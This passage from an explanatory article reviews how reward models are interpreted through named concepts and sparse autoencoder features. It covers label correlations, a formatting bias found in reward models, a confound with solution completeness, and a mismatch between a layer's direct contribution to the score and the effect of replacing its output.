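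| Model | Agreement | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Earlier debiasing method | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The method clearly reduces reliance on misleading cues, though 0.60 is not far above chance. It can help in practice even though the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Features that people name in advance

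Another approach is to choose the features first and have people label them. *HelpSteer2* (2024), by Wang, Dong and colleagues, had about 1,000 annotators rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then trained a reward model with one output for each quality. This fixes the coordinates, because an output that has to match the correctness ratings would make errors if it blended correctness with verbosity.

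But the labels don't remove the correlations. The ratings for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943. In a linear regression with two features, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.943 this factor is about 9, so estimating the two weights as precisely as if the features were uncorrelated would take about nine times as much data.

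The observer also chooses the labels. Replacing correctness with "helpfulness beyond correctness" would change the weights without changing any score, just as replacing the robot's charge with the total does.

A fixed list of named concepts doesn't guarantee fixed weights either. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) compute the reward as a weighted sum of scores on ten concepts, including correctness, truthfulness, honesty and verbosity. A second part of the model sets the weights according to the prompt, so a concept such as verbosity has no single weight. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels in their experiments, so the scores partly reflect how GPT-4o applies those words.

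GPT-4o can be a reasonable substitute for human labellers. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had both GPT-4o and people rate how relevant 500 SAE features were to safety, and the ratings were identical for more than 80% of the features. However, agreement on what a feature is about doesn't settle how to interpret its weight.

### Checks that could support a weight

One check is to train the model again with another SAE and compare the results. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, did something similar for features of good reasoning. They trained an SAE on a language model's activations from high-reward and low-reward solutions, and a small group of its features separated the two kinds with a score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. An SAE that had never been trained on data selected by reward scored 0.01.

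They also found a simpler explanation for the original result. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% ended with a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Boxed answers, length and a properly closed reasoning section alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.70. The features seem to have mostly tracked whether a solution was complete rather than whether its reasoning was good.

A second check is to score responses that have one of the correlated features without the others. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested whether existing reward models favour neat formatting over correct content. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same content, where only one response in each pair had headings, bold text and lists. They found the ten SAE features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set these features to zero while the reward models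 scored new responses.

In six reward models, this raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on average when the wrong response had better formatting. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when the correct response had better formatting, and by only 1.0 point when both had the same formatting. One would expect this pattern if the features mainly carried a preference for formatting.

A feature's name and role in one reward model are an unreliable guide to its role in another. When Sun and colleagues removed ten features from a reward model called Tulu that they had found in a different reward model, Tulu's accuracy on equally formatted responses fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Removing the ten features they had found in Tulu itself hardly changed this accuracy. The features from the other model must therefore have affected more in Tulu than how it scores formatting.

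A third check is to edit one feature and compare the change in the score with the feature's supposed contribution. In SARM the two agree automatically, because the features feed directly into the score. In an ordinary reward model, a feature in an earlier layer also affects the score through all the layers after it.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured how much a layer's direct contribution to the score can differ from the effect of replacing its output. In one example, the last layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its output with the output for a worse response barely changed the score. Replacing the first layer's output in the same way changed the score by 30.3 points. Across the 64 parts of each of two reward models, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. These averages come from only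 three pairs of responses per model, but they don't support using a part's contribution to estimate its effect.

Nadaf also added directions for several concepts to one reward model's activations. The directions for confidence and hedging raised the score by similar amounts, although the concepts are roughly opposites. Both directions probably contain something else that the model rewards. Nadaf's software can compute a weight for each SAE feature in an ordinary reward model, but Nadaf hasn't yet tested how much of the reward those features explain.
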